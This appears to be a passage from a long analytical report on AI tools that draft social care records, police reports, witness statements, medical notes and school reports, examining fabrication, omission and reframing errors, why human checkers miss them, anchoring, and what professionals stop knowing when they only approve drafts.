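The tools also reproduced language about children that social workers have spent years trying to get rid of. One worker called her tool's language about the children in her care "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. CASCAIDr's summary of the study describes the generated language as more formal and clinical, and less centred on the person, than current good practice. This matters to the people described, who have a right to ask for their files and may read them decades later.

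One worker said the tool had gone from giving her assessment to giving the AI's. That can happen even when the draft has none of the errors above. Suppose a social worker asks a mother how she is sleeping, hears "not great, but who does with a baby", and writes nothing because she thinks this is ordinary tiredness. That is an assessment, and if the AI's draft lists "the mother reports disrupted sleep" under risks, it contains a different one. Lacey's contributors had the same worry, that the record no longer shows what the person said, what the AI inferred, and what the practitioner concluded.

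The study doesn't show how common these errors are, because interviews don't yield an error rate. The people interviewed described the cases they remembered, out of an unknown number of drafts, and they could only describe errors that somebody had caught. None of them said that errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records, which suggests that some people miss errors in their own. Estimating the error rate would require comparing a random sample of finished records with their recordings. Councils have mostly measured hours saved instead, and Parker notes that they have no detailed information on how the tools compare for accuracy or bias.

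### A police report made from sound

Draft One, the police product that Stanley criticised in his white paper for the ACLU (2024), shows most clearly how starting with audio shapes a report. The officer selects a body-camera video. The software transcribes the sound, and a language model, which was GPT-4 when Stanley wrote, writes the report from the transcript. Axon, the manufacturer, says the software summarises all the dialogue. It also leaves several blanks in each draft, which the officer must fill in before copying or submitting the text.

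Suppose an officer stops a car and asks the driver for his licence. The driver has glassy eyes and an open bottle between his feet, but neither of them mentions the bottle. The camera films it, but the model drafts the report only from what was said, so the first draft mentions the licence and leaves out the bottle.

Axon assures customers that the drafts contain no creative embellishment and take their details "straight from the source". If so, that protects against fabrication but not against omissions. A model that keeps strictly to the transcript will leave out everything that nobody said, and the better it follows its instructions, the more reliably it will do so.

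Words can also mislead a model about what happened. If an officer shouts "stop resisting" during an arrest, those words go into the transcript whether or not the man is resisting. A model that works from the transcript can't tell whether he was, as someone watching the video could.

Axon accepts that audio has limits, since key details "can often be visual or surface after the call". During 2025 it added a way for officers to narrate or type what the recording missed, including what they saw or smelled, what they learned later, and why they acted as they did (Axon, 2025). The software also now warns officers when a poor transcript is likely to produce a poor draft. Axon's current product sheet, *Draft One*, describes drafts made from transcripts and context from the officer.

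This is an improvement, and it brings Draft One closer to the dictation that Stanley recommended. It helps most when the officer narrates the whole stop, which amounts to dictating the report. An officer who adds nothing still gets a complete-looking report based on sound alone. Officers who add nothing may well work in departments that bought the tool because they were short-staffed, and such departments are still adopting it. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) reported in October that some forces struggling to find staff were using it to save time.

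### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

Hertfordshire Constabulary in England interviews some victims of domestic abuse by video call, and it piloted a tool called ADA that turns the audio into a witness statement. ADA produced a first draft two or three minutes after the call ended. The officer then corrected the draft, and the witness read and signed it.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, examined the first version of ADA for the Open University. They compared 14 statements written by the AI with 8 written without it, and interviewed officers and others involved, including three officers who had used ADA. These were the clearest differences in the writing:

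| Average per statement | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| Words per sentence | 18.7 | 26.8 |
| Characters per word | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Flesch reading ease | 53.1 | 63.1 |

The Flesch score runs from about 0 to 100, and 60 to 70 counts as plain English. It falls by 1.015 points for each extra word in the average sentence and by 84.6 points for each extra syllable in the average word. The AI's shorter sentences should therefore have made its score about 8 points higher. Its score was instead 10 points lower, so its longer words must have lowered it by about 18 points.

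A witness statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words, so long words added by the AI are a problem for the evidence as well as the style. One draft contained the word "insidious", which the officer knew the witness had not used. Early versions replaced swear words with asterisks, although courts want them left in. Evaluators used software to classify the writing style of the statements, and it labelled the AI's text "academic prose" six times as often as the officers' text. Officers worried that witnesses would seem less believable if they spoke differently in court from the way their statements were written, even if they had told the truth both times.

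ADA also invented details. The error log from its development records a description of a woman "of average height and brown hair" whom nobody had described, and a threat timed at around 18:00 when the witness had given no time. One draft gave a man a "known history of violence" that did not come up in the interview. Another had a witness say that the weather was clear and nothing blocked her view.

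The model invented details about height, build, time, weather and a clear line of sight, which an officer would ask about if a witness's identification of somebody might be in doubt. It probably added them because statements of this kind usually contain them and this witness had given none. They are plausible for the same reason, and they would be useful to a prosecutor. That makes them worse than the appearance in one transcript of Akhilesh Yadav, an Indian politician whom nobody was going to charge.

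One part of the evaluation compares an AI statement with an officer's statement from the same interview, with the details disguised. In the officer's version, the man pins the woman down by putting his hands around her neck after she has told him she is leaving and refused him money. In the AI's version, he attacks her by "attempting to strangle" her because he is angry that she had locked her phone. When she calls 999 on another day, he knocks the phone out of her hand in the officer's version, but takes it and disconnects the call in the AI's. The officer's statement gives the date of each incident, while the AI's gives only "a Sunday morning" and "a particular Saturday night".

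Strangulation has been a separate offence in England since 2022, so the choice of verb could affect the charge. The missing dates could matter just as much. Where the two summaries differ, readers can't tell which is right, because the officer was also summarising from an interview and the published comparison doesn't include the recording. The comparison does show that two summaries of one conversation can differ on why a man attacked his partner, and that someone who read only one of them wouldn't suspect the difference.

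Officers found that ADA had trouble separating relevant details from irrelevant ones. Its drafts introduced every person the witness had mentioned, including a new partner who had nothing to do with the offence, and jumped back and forth in time. Because the tool used only the audio of the call, a draft included an injury only if somebody spoke about it. Some officers therefore planned to ask the witness to describe her injuries. Another preferred to raise the subject naturally, by saying that he could see a bruise and asking how it happened. The statement template can also shape the conversation, even though it comes fourth in the process. One officer rearranged the whole interview to follow the template's sections, which reduced editing, but colleagues feared that such interviews would become robotic and that witnesses would disclose less.

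This was a small study of an early product. It covered 22 statements, most of them from test transcripts and none from a live prosecution, and a revised ADA was ready for trials by the time the study was published. Its reading scores and fabrication count are therefore weak evidence about tools on sale now. But a newer model working from the same audio would also miss the injuries.

### Fabrication, omission and reframing

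It is more useful to separate these faults into fabrication, omission and reframing than to call them all "hallucination", as people tend to do, because the single term suggests that they will go away together. The clear weather was a fabrication, and a bruise left out because nobody mentioned it would be an omission. In reframing, the facts come from the source, but the wording, emphasis or order leads the reader to a different conclusion. Examples are "disrupted sleep" under a heading for risks and a page about the dog with one line about the parents' fights.

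Fabrications should become rarer as models improve, because a person or a second model can check the draft for sentences that have no basis in the transcript. Developers can therefore count fabrications and work to reduce them. In Hertfordshire, fabrications became much rarer as officers reported them, although the early fixes caused some new errors. Transcription mistakes should become rarer too, since most recordings have one correct transcript. Neither kind of error is guaranteed to disappear, and the last few fabrications may be the most plausible ones.

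Better models will also reduce some omissions. A good one should give parents' fights more weight than the weather in a child's record. Software that analysed the video could detect the bottle in the car. But no model can include information it never received, such as the smell of the flat, the remark in the corridor or the way a child moved behind her sister when her uncle came in. Even with every word, a model can't always identify what matters. The falling-out in March matters to Owen's teacher because of what she has seen since, but a model with only the transcript could reasonably leave it out.

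Reframing is harder still, because often no correct version exists. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) describes an exception, in which Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's when it summarised case notes. Similar needs should be described in similar words, so developers can test for this slant by changing only the person's sex in the notes, and then correct it. Parker points out that a social worker could hardly spot the slant from a single record, because each sentence looks reasonable.

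But no such test can settle whether Owen is "quiet", "withdrawn" or "thoughtful", because all three may fit the transcript. The right word depends on what his teacher has concluded about him, and if she hasn't told the model, it has to guess. A more capable model will choose a more fluent and plausible word, but that word will match her conclusion only by luck.

Some errors fall between inventing a statement and reframing a real one. If the person in the Ada Lovelace study had said she couldn't go on like this, meaning her job, a model that wrote "suicidal ideation" would have fabricated a symptom by reframing what she said. A checker looking for support in the transcript might accept her sentence as evidence. Lacey's contributors sensibly asked for separate checks on the transcript and the summary, covering critical omissions, bias and respectful language as well as accuracy.

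### Better listening and fuller files

None of this shows that records were better when people wrote them by hand. A social worker who writes up a visit three days later also forgets things, tidies up what people said and chooses the wrong word. Parker accepts that the tools, used responsibly, may produce notes at least as good as a stretched social worker's. The AI's errors are easy to see mainly because there is a recording to compare them with, and nobody seems to have checked handwritten notes against recordings on any scale.

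The tools may also improve the conversation, which would give the record better material. One Hertfordshire officer usually took three or four pages of notes during a call and needed less than one with ADA. Officers said they could look at the person on the screen, no longer had to ask fast talkers to repeat themselves, and had the "headspace" to think of better questions. With less to write down, one looked up the history of the case during the call and asked about earlier incidents. An officer with dyslexia, who had always found that typing notes distracted them from the witness, found it easier to build rapport. Morgan says some of his staff estimated that they had spent 30 to 40% of the time in complex meetings writing things down.

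This is a strong argument, because no later stage can supply the answer to a question that nobody asked. If not having to type lets the officer notice the bruise and ask about it, the AI statement will include an injury that might have been left out of her own.

The evidence for this comes almost entirely from the people who record the conversations. Nobody interviewed the Hertfordshire witnesses, and one sceptical officer asked whether any witness had ever complained about a lack of eye contact. At the CELCIS webinar, Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment that gives some idea of how the people being recorded might feel. He and his colleagues had English carers read about a social care assessment in which the social worker either took notes by hand or used an AI tool. When the scenario mentioned that the social worker checked the AI's summary, carers rated the assessment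 higher than the handwritten version for transparency and for gathering enough information for a fair decision. They rated it lower for privacy and for treating the person as a person rather than a case. These are reactions to a written scenario, and an attentive social worker might well change them.

Fuller records may also help people long after the conversation. Lacey's contributors thought that transcripts could settle disputes about who said what, if somebody keeps them. Adults who grew up in care often ask to see their files, and Morgan believes they will now find a more detailed account of their early years. For some, who have few photographs and no parent to ask, the file is the main record of that time. In CELCIS's *Piecing together the past*, a student, Chris Marshall, recalls being emotionally disengaged from most things until he got his records, because "I didn't know who I was".

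Trivia such as the weather, the jokes and the name of the dog is clutter to a judge who must decide where a child will live, but it may be the best thing in the file for that child at thirty. A handwritten record would almost certainly have left it out, and a social worker limited to 500 words would be right to do so. Keeping the full transcript alongside a short record would serve both readers, though it would reduce the privacy of everyone who spoke.

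But the adult reading that file depends on it more than anyone else. The social worker knew the family and could delete a reference to suicidal thoughts that nobody had voiced. Twenty years later, the mother may be dead, the social worker retired and the audio gone, and her son will have no way of knowing that she never voiced such thoughts.

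## Why people miss errors when they check an AI draft

The social worker who deleted the mention of suicidal ideation did what councils and suppliers expect of the person who signs a record. Almost every organisation that uses AI drafts relies on people to catch errors this way. But when researchers have counted, experienced professionals have missed half or more of the serious errors. Haste explains some of this, but checking a finished text is also a different task from writing one.

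### Starting from the text instead of the person

When Owen's teacher writes his report from scratch, she starts by thinking about how he has got on in groups. That reminds her of the falling-out in March, and then of how he has been more cheerful since half-term. When she checks an AI draft, she starts by reading "Owen is a capable reader who is still developing his confidence in group work", decides that it isn't really wrong, and moves on without recalling the falling-out.

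Omissions are harder to spot than false statements because the person checking the draft has to recognise what is absent. *For the record*, a review of 57 studies of AI in clinical documentation (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), makes this point. It cites reported rates of 1.47% of sentences in AI notes for fabrications and 3.45% of sentences in transcripts for omissions. A transcript is usually much longer than the note, so omissions outnumber fabrications by more than the ratio of those percentages. However, 44% of the fabrications could have caused major harm, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

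Wrong or missing facts are harder to notice in a well-written draft. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast about police reports, the data scientist Anthony Berghammer says a user might decide that the draft reads better than anything they could write, so they only need to skim it. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, says on the same podcast that he has yet to see an officer get into trouble in cross-examination over a misspelled word. Officers often get into trouble there over facts that are wrong or missing.

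People also check less carefully when they rarely find errors. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, told RTI International that users watch a new tool closely at first, then "get comfy" and become complacent. A teacher who has checked forty drafts and found nothing wrong has good evidence that the next one is probably fine too. But if she reads it less carefully for that reason, she may not notice if it is about the wrong child.

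### Twenty doctors and four bad drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how often doctors catch errors in AI drafts (summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). In a simulation, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics each received 18 messages from fictitious patients, with an AI draft reply to each, and edited the drafts before sending them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

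On average, the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the problem, and only one doctor dealt with all four.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four AI-drafted messages to patients. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, another gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. Only five doctors caught the error in the fourth, which gave general advice about stomach bugs when a child had the textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

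Catching the typo depends on attention, and catching the error in the vaccine advice depends on up-to-date knowledge. Catching the error about the sick child depends on asking what might be wrong with the child. Most family doctors would presumably ask this if they read the parent's message without a draft. With a draft beside the message, it is easier to ask instead whether the draft is a decent reply about a stomach bug, which it may well have been.

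Seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without editing it. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each draft and left the error in. Changing a greeting or softening a phrase can feel like checking, and it looks like checking in an audit. A manager who counts edited drafts would therefore learn very little about how many errors staff had removed.

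Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use. They had no reason to think otherwise, because people who miss an error don't find out that they missed it. The social workers who noticed AI errors only in their colleagues' records may also have missed errors in their own without knowing it.

The study is small, and its miss rate could be too high, because doctors may concentrate less when no real patient is waiting. It could also be too low, because more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which is probably far more than doctors meet at work. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts may have dulled the doctors' vigilance, and at work the share of sound drafts is probably higher. No group of doctors answered the same messages unaided, so the study can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. A current model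 would probably recognise it, but a better model doesn't make doctors read more closely, and the two-thirds miss rate measures how they read.

### What 92 police supervisors noticed

Biro's doctors checked drafts that would go out in their own names. Many records then go to a second checker who didn't witness the events, such as a headteacher or a police sergeant. Adams and colleagues (2026) tested that second check with 92 American police supervisors, who had been responsible for approving reports for 21.8 years on average. The supervisors made 354 ratings of 80 reports from an earlier randomised trial, without knowing which involved AI. Officers had drafted 20 of the 80 with Draft One, according to the ACLU.

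The supervisors could not tell the AI-assisted reports from the ordinary ones. Given one of each, they would have picked out the AI-assisted report half the time, no better than guessing. The overall quality scores did not differ either, but the supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). If there were no real difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance about four times in a hundred. Adams told the ACLU that the effect was like moving a report from the 50th percentile to the 36th.

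All six ratings were lower for AI. If each were an independent coin toss, the chance of all six landing the same way would be 2 × (½)⁶, or 0.031, the figure the researchers give. But the ratings aren't independent, because a sergeant who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on everything. And one p-value of 0.038 among six ratings is weaker evidence than it would be alone. The supervisors probably sensed something wrong, but the evidence is modest.

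They then approved both kinds of report at the same rate, about 22%.

Adams and colleagues see this as a failure of oversight. The AI reports used longer words and were harder to read, which matters to jurors and other non-specialists, but the supervisors gave readability no weight when they judged quality. They also rated the AI reports as less complete, as one would expect of text drafted from a transcript alone, but approved them just as often.

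The ACLU argues that AI prose may fool other people but not experienced police managers, who seem to recognise that it makes reports less accurate and useful.

The ACLU and Adams and colleagues are describing the same ratings, and the ACLU is right that a lower score for accuracy means somebody noticed something. But Adams and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a sergeant's doubts about a report help the driver named in it only if the sergeant acts on them.

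"Approved them anyway" overstates this result. The supervisors rejected nearly four in five reports of each kind, and they did not reject the AI-assisted ones more often. If the ratings were spread evenly, only about 89 of them concerned AI-assisted reports, so a difference in approval of up to ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

### The pull of a suggested answer

Neither experiment shows how much a draft changes the checker's judgment, because nobody recorded what the doctors or supervisors would have concluded without it. To isolate this effect, known as anchoring, researchers need each person's conclusions both with and without the draft.

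In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. After a two-week break, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate in view. They had to do half of the images under time pressure.

Researchers usually express the pull of advice as a fraction:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

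If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 60% and she settles on 50%, she has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's figure, so the weight she gave it is 0.5. Ignoring the AI gives a weight of 0, and adopting its figure gives 1. Using a statistical model built on the same idea, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier one. The AI's estimate had more influence when time was short and less when the expert was more experienced.

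Moving an estimate partway toward good advice is usually sensible, because the average of two independent estimates tends to be more accurate than either one alone. The experts performed better overall with the AI. The harm came when the AI was wrong. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's. Earlier medical studies that Rosbach and colleagues cite found rates of 6% to 11%. They also cite a meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which found that faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

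The experts had at least made a first estimate, but a teacher who opens the draft before thinking about Owen has none to put into the formula. If she agrees with the draft that he lacks confidence, no one, including her, can tell whether she believed it before reading it.

Marks are easier to study than confidence because there is a right mark to compare them with. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, others that an AI had. The mark was always wrong. In one version the pupil had four of five answers right and deserved an 8, and in the other the pupil had only one right and deserved a 2. The teachers could see which answers were right, so they could work out the fair mark by counting them.

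When work that deserved an 8 had been marked too low, teachers who thought a colleague had marked it ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, and those who thought an AI had marked it ended up 1.59 points away. The raw difference is 14%, but after statistical adjustment it was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, it made no detectable difference whether teachers thought a colleague or an AI had given it. Teachers seem more willing to accept that an AI is right when it is strict. The effect was strongest among younger, highly educated and technically confident teachers, who are also the most likely to volunteer for a school's AI trial.

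The larger effect here may have nothing to do with AI, since Goulas and colleagues report that teachers stuck closely to the suggested mark whether it came from AI or another teacher. They had no group who marked the work without a suggestion, so they can't say how much of the 1.39 points was anchoring and how much was ordinary disagreement about marks. But the answers were already ticked and crossed, which left little room for disagreement. If the AI marks a pupil too low, her teacher therefore starts from that low mark and is a little slower to doubt it than if another teacher had suggested it.

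### When people do catch the errors

O'Kane and colleagues say human review makes a meaningful difference, and cite a fall from 63.6% to 7.8% in the share of medical notes with a clinically significant error. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which followed 217 notes that American doctors dictated in 2016. Software turned the dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it.

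| Stage | Notes with a significant error | Significant errors in all |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists made nearly all of these corrections, cutting the number of significant errors by 91%, from 468 to 41. The doctors then cut it to 21, so they missed about half of the errors that reached them. Those errors were presumably harder to spot, but the doctors had dictated the notes themselves and knew the patients. Their miss rate was close to that of the doctors in Biro's study.

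The transcriptionists had several advantages over somebody checking an AI draft. Correcting text was their whole job. The software made about seven errors in every hundred words, so they knew that each paragraph would contain some. Many of the errors were also absurd, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial" in one note and a patient "driving an Academy" instead of a Camry in another. Each error also had one right correction, which was what the doctor had said. A modern AI draft has fewer errors, and they are rarely that absurd and look like the rest of the text.

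Zhou and colleagues describe one error that looked like the rest of the text. A doctor prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", leaving an instruction to take it every four hours. Both the transcriptionist and the doctor missed the error. The sentence was still good English, and the missing words were the only sign of a problem.

Even people whose only task is to find errors miss some. Zhou's team had two trained annotators mark up the same notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors that the other found.

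There is also evidence that professionals don't send everything the AI drafts for them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of the AI drafts they received for patient messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in other live trials also used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. These findings qualify the results of a simulation in which every message came with a draft to edit. But a doctor may ignore a draft because typing a short reply is quicker than reading three paragraphs, and Biro's study showed that an error can remain in a draft after a doctor edits it.

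Medical diagnosis provides better evidence. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether they used the AI as a first opinion or a second. This suggests that anchoring on an AI's opinion doesn't always do more harm than good. People can benefit from relying on an AI when the question has a right answer and the AI is usually right, even though they miss some of its mistakes. A school report contains some questions of this kind, such as the attendance figure, and others that only the teacher can settle.

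### From two minutes to every line

Social workers who use AI note-takers disagree widely about what checking involves. Oliver Bruff told the CELCIS webinar that some spend two minutes skimming the draft for glaring errors before pasting it into the council's system. Others go through it line by line, comparing it with what they remember of talking to the child, and take so long that the tool saves them no time. Most fall in between. Every supplier his team spoke to relied on a human in the loop, but there was very little agreement on what that person should do.

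Reading 500 words once takes about two minutes, so a two-minute check leaves no time to compare them with anything. The line-by-line check is much better at catching false statements, but it still starts from the draft, so the worker has to notice for herself that the grandmother's offer is missing. To look for omissions properly, she would have to read the transcript, which at the same speed would take more than half an hour for an hour's conversation. Few people who adopted the tool to save time will do that.

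Whether people catch an error depends on the effort of correcting it as well as the effort of finding it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct the wrong figures they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, and attitudes to AI mattered more than age or any other demographic factor.

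The participants were members of the public doing an online task, with no child's future at stake. But checking a care record involves the same imbalance. Accepting a sentence takes no effort, deleting one takes a second, and adding a missing paragraph means writing it. A social worker with six more records to finish has a small reason, each time, to accept the draft as it is. Beck's findings also suggest that a council shouldn't leave the checking to the staff keenest on the tool, who are also the most likely to be using it.

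Some councils add a check by a manager. In Dumfries and Galloway, Stephen Morgan wants team managers to make sure that records are personal to the child and "don't look as though they've been developed by artificial Intelligence". Checking that a record is personal to the child is a good test, but 92 police supervisors failed at spotting AI writing, and a record that doesn't look AI-written may only be better disguised.

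### How many errors get through

The number of faulty documents that an organisation issues depends on how many it produces, how often the drafts are wrong, and how often the checker misses it:

errors issued = documents × error rate × miss rate

The figures in this example are invented, except for the miss rate. Suppose 300 primary teachers each write 30 reports from AI drafts, for a total of 9,000, and 5% of the drafts contain an error serious enough to mislead a parent or next year's teacher. If the teachers miss the error in two thirds of these 450 faulty drafts, as the doctors in Biro's study did, they catch 150 and send 300 home.

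The tool would look reliable to the teachers, because each would catch only one error every two years on average and wouldn't know about the one she sent home every year.

Whether 300, or 3.3% of the reports, is a lot depends on how many errors the teachers would make without AI. If more than 3.3% of the reports teachers write themselves contain an equally serious mistake, then AI drafting with an imperfect check is more accurate. That is quite possible, since a tired teacher may paste in the wrong name. There seems to be no good measurement for school reports, but the records people write in other fields are far from complete. O'Kane and colleagues cite a nursing study in which 50.5% of the patient problems that staff discussed aloud never reached the written record. Some of those omissions may have been deliberate, but surely not all of them. In direct comparisons, AI left out less information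 than clinicians did but made up more.

Better models make fewer errors, but if the complacency that Quinn describes is real, they also lead people to miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Whether more or fewer errors get through depends on which rate changes faster. The first row of the table is the example above, and the other two are variations on it.

| Drafts with an error | Errors missed | Faulty drafts | Caught | Sent home |
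|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | two thirds | 450 | 150 | 300 |
| 4% | nine tenths | 360 | 36 | 324 |
| 1% | nine tenths | 90 | 9 | 81 |

A small improvement in the model can increase the number of errors that reach parents, as it does when 4% of drafts are faulty and teachers have become less careful. A large improvement outweighs almost any amount of inattention, because once fewer than 3.3% of drafts are faulty, fewer than 300 errors reach parents even if nobody checks.

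By the last row, though, the teachers catch only nine of the 90 errors. If reading each draft takes three minutes, they spend 450 hours checking, or 50 hours per error caught, compared with three hours in the first row. A headteacher could reasonably ask whether that is a good use of their time. Families affected by the remaining 81 errors would be worse off in one respect than those affected by the original 300, because the adults around the child would have even less reason to suspect a mistake.

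The formula also leaves out choices with no single right answer, such as whether to write "quiet" or "withdrawn". The error rate could fall to zero while the AI still made that choice in every report in the county.

Errors from one tool are also more likely to follow a pattern than the same number of errors from 300 teachers. Beck and colleagues cite work by Fort and Sagot (2010) on data labelling, in which people who corrected a machine's suggestions left more systematic errors, while people who worked alone made more random ones. Tired teachers get different things wrong about different children. If an AI tends to describe quiet boys as lacking confidence, every school that uses it sends home the same mistake, and none of the reports looks odd beside the others. However, a developer who spots the pattern can correct it in all 9,000 reports at once, which isn't possible with the varied errors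 of 300 teachers.

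## What people stop knowing when they stop writing

Suppose the AI draft of Owen's report contains no errors, and his teacher reads it, agrees with it and signs it. In July his mother asks her why he goes quiet in groups and whether it will pass. The teacher could answer if she had worked that out while writing the report herself, but if she only approved a correct sentence about his quietness, she may have nothing to add to it.

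The worry behind this example is an argument in three steps:

1. To compose a report, a teacher has to recall the child's year, compare the things she recalls, and decide what they amount to.
2. If she starts from an AI draft, she only has to decide whether the text is acceptable.
3. She therefore misses the understanding that she would have gained by recalling, comparing and deciding.

A better model wouldn't help, because the draft in this argument is already perfect. But any step in the argument could be wrong. By June the teacher may know Owen so well that she learns nothing by writing about him, or she may think as hard when reviewing a draft as she would when writing her own.

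### From composing to approving

In Flower and Hayes's classic psychological model of writing, the writer proposes ideas, translates them into language, transcribes the language as text, and evaluates the result. Proposing begins with a search of memory. When AI writes the draft, people only have to evaluate it, and they can evaluate a sentence without searching their memory for much.

For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to write about the impact of social media on society. When a writer paused, usually for about two seconds, an AI assistant suggested how the text might continue. The researchers had set it to favour one side of the question. Straight after each session, they replayed it, stopping at the suggestions to ask what the writer had been thinking.

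The writers began much as the model predicts. One thought of friends made during the pandemic, and another of friends a spouse had lost in online political arguments. When the suggestions appeared, they switched to asking themselves whether they agreed. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," said one, who found it easier to read a sentence and decide whether to agree with it than to come up with one.

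Many writers accepted any suggestion that didn't contradict them. One who had planned to focus on the benefits of social media accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". A teacher could easily accept "Owen lacks confidence" for the same reason.

The writers still felt in control because they could delete any suggestion they disliked. "I have my free will, I hope," one said. But they were mostly judging the assistant's ideas and no longer looking for their own.

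Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, 462 of them without AI. People who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. Some of this link probably arose because the assistant based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed. The interviews are better evidence that the suggestions changed what people thought about.

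A tool that writes whole reports delivers the draft before the teacher has started, so she may never begin the search of memory that these writers at least began before the suggestions interrupted them. She can also refuse to work this way. One of the 19 typed fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing. So the second step of the argument describes a strong temptation that some people resist.

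### Whether writers remember the case

People usually remember things they produced themselves better than things they only read or heard, which psychologists call the generation effect. Doctors have long relied on something like it. Chen (2026), in *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*, lists four purposes of a patient's note, and the first is a "note to self" that reminds the doctor of her reasoning. *Clinician as editor* (2024), an essay in The Lancet, also describes the note as a memory aid and a place for clinical reasoning.

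Some doctors who use AI note-takers say the notes don't bring an appointment back to them. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, an interview study, one doctor said that rereading their own note from the previous month usually gave them the whole picture within 15 seconds. The AI's notes didn't, and the doctor suspected that the act of taking notes "solidifies things in my brain". After about three months with a transcription tool, a GP columnist for Pulse Today found that the notes recorded the facts of the previous appointment, but he couldn't recall the appointment at all.

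Another GP, benngooch, in *I Was an Enthusiastic Early Adopter of AI Scribes*, describes reading a note on a patient he had seen six weeks earlier. The note was comprehensive and he could find no factual errors in it, but he did not recognise it. If the argument is right, we should expect cases like this, in which the record is correct but the doctor who signed it no longer knows the case.

But doctors who publish articles about giving up a tool may not be typical. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England, found only a few users whose AI summaries did not remind them of the consultation. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, clinicians said the notes helped them recall patients in more detail than they would have written down themselves. Both groups may be right, since a fuller note gives a doctor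 more facts to look up, but she may still not remember the patient.

These reports probably apply less well to teachers than to police officers and duty social workers, who may meet someone once and write about it that evening. Owen's teacher sees him every day and won't forget who he is. It is more likely that she has never connected the things she has seen.

The best-known experiment on memory and AI writing is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025). Over three sessions, 54 people wrote essays with a language model, a search engine or no help, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Those who used the language model were the worst at quoting from their own essays and felt the least ownership of them. Eighteen people from the language-model and unaided groups returned for a fourth session, in which the two groups swapped conditions.

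Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, find serious faults in this work. They calculate that a study of this design needed about 159 people. Some comparisons between essay topics relied on two to four essays per group. The results and discussion sections also differ on which of the two groups quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

They also doubt that reciting a sentence from an essay measures understanding. A teacher needs to be able to explain Owen's report, not recite it. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants about the arguments in their essays, which is much closer to a test of whether people can defend what they have signed, but reported no results from those questions.

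The people who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those who had no help. Stanković and colleagues use this result to argue against the broad claim that handing any part of a task to a tool harms people's thinking. The result fits quite well with the narrower claim that people remember less of their essays when a tool composes the sentences, since the search engine users looked things up but wrote their own sentences. With 18 people in each group, though, the experiment is too small to establish either claim.

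### When the draft changes the memory

A draft can also give the person who signs it a false memory. Since the 1970s, experiments have shown that misleading information after an event can distort what people remember of it. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation*, tested whether an AI-generated police report can do this. They had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report of it that was either accurate or contained false information. The participants then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

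The false information significantly impaired their memory and influenced how they saw the incident. The effects were strongest in people who identified strongly with the police.

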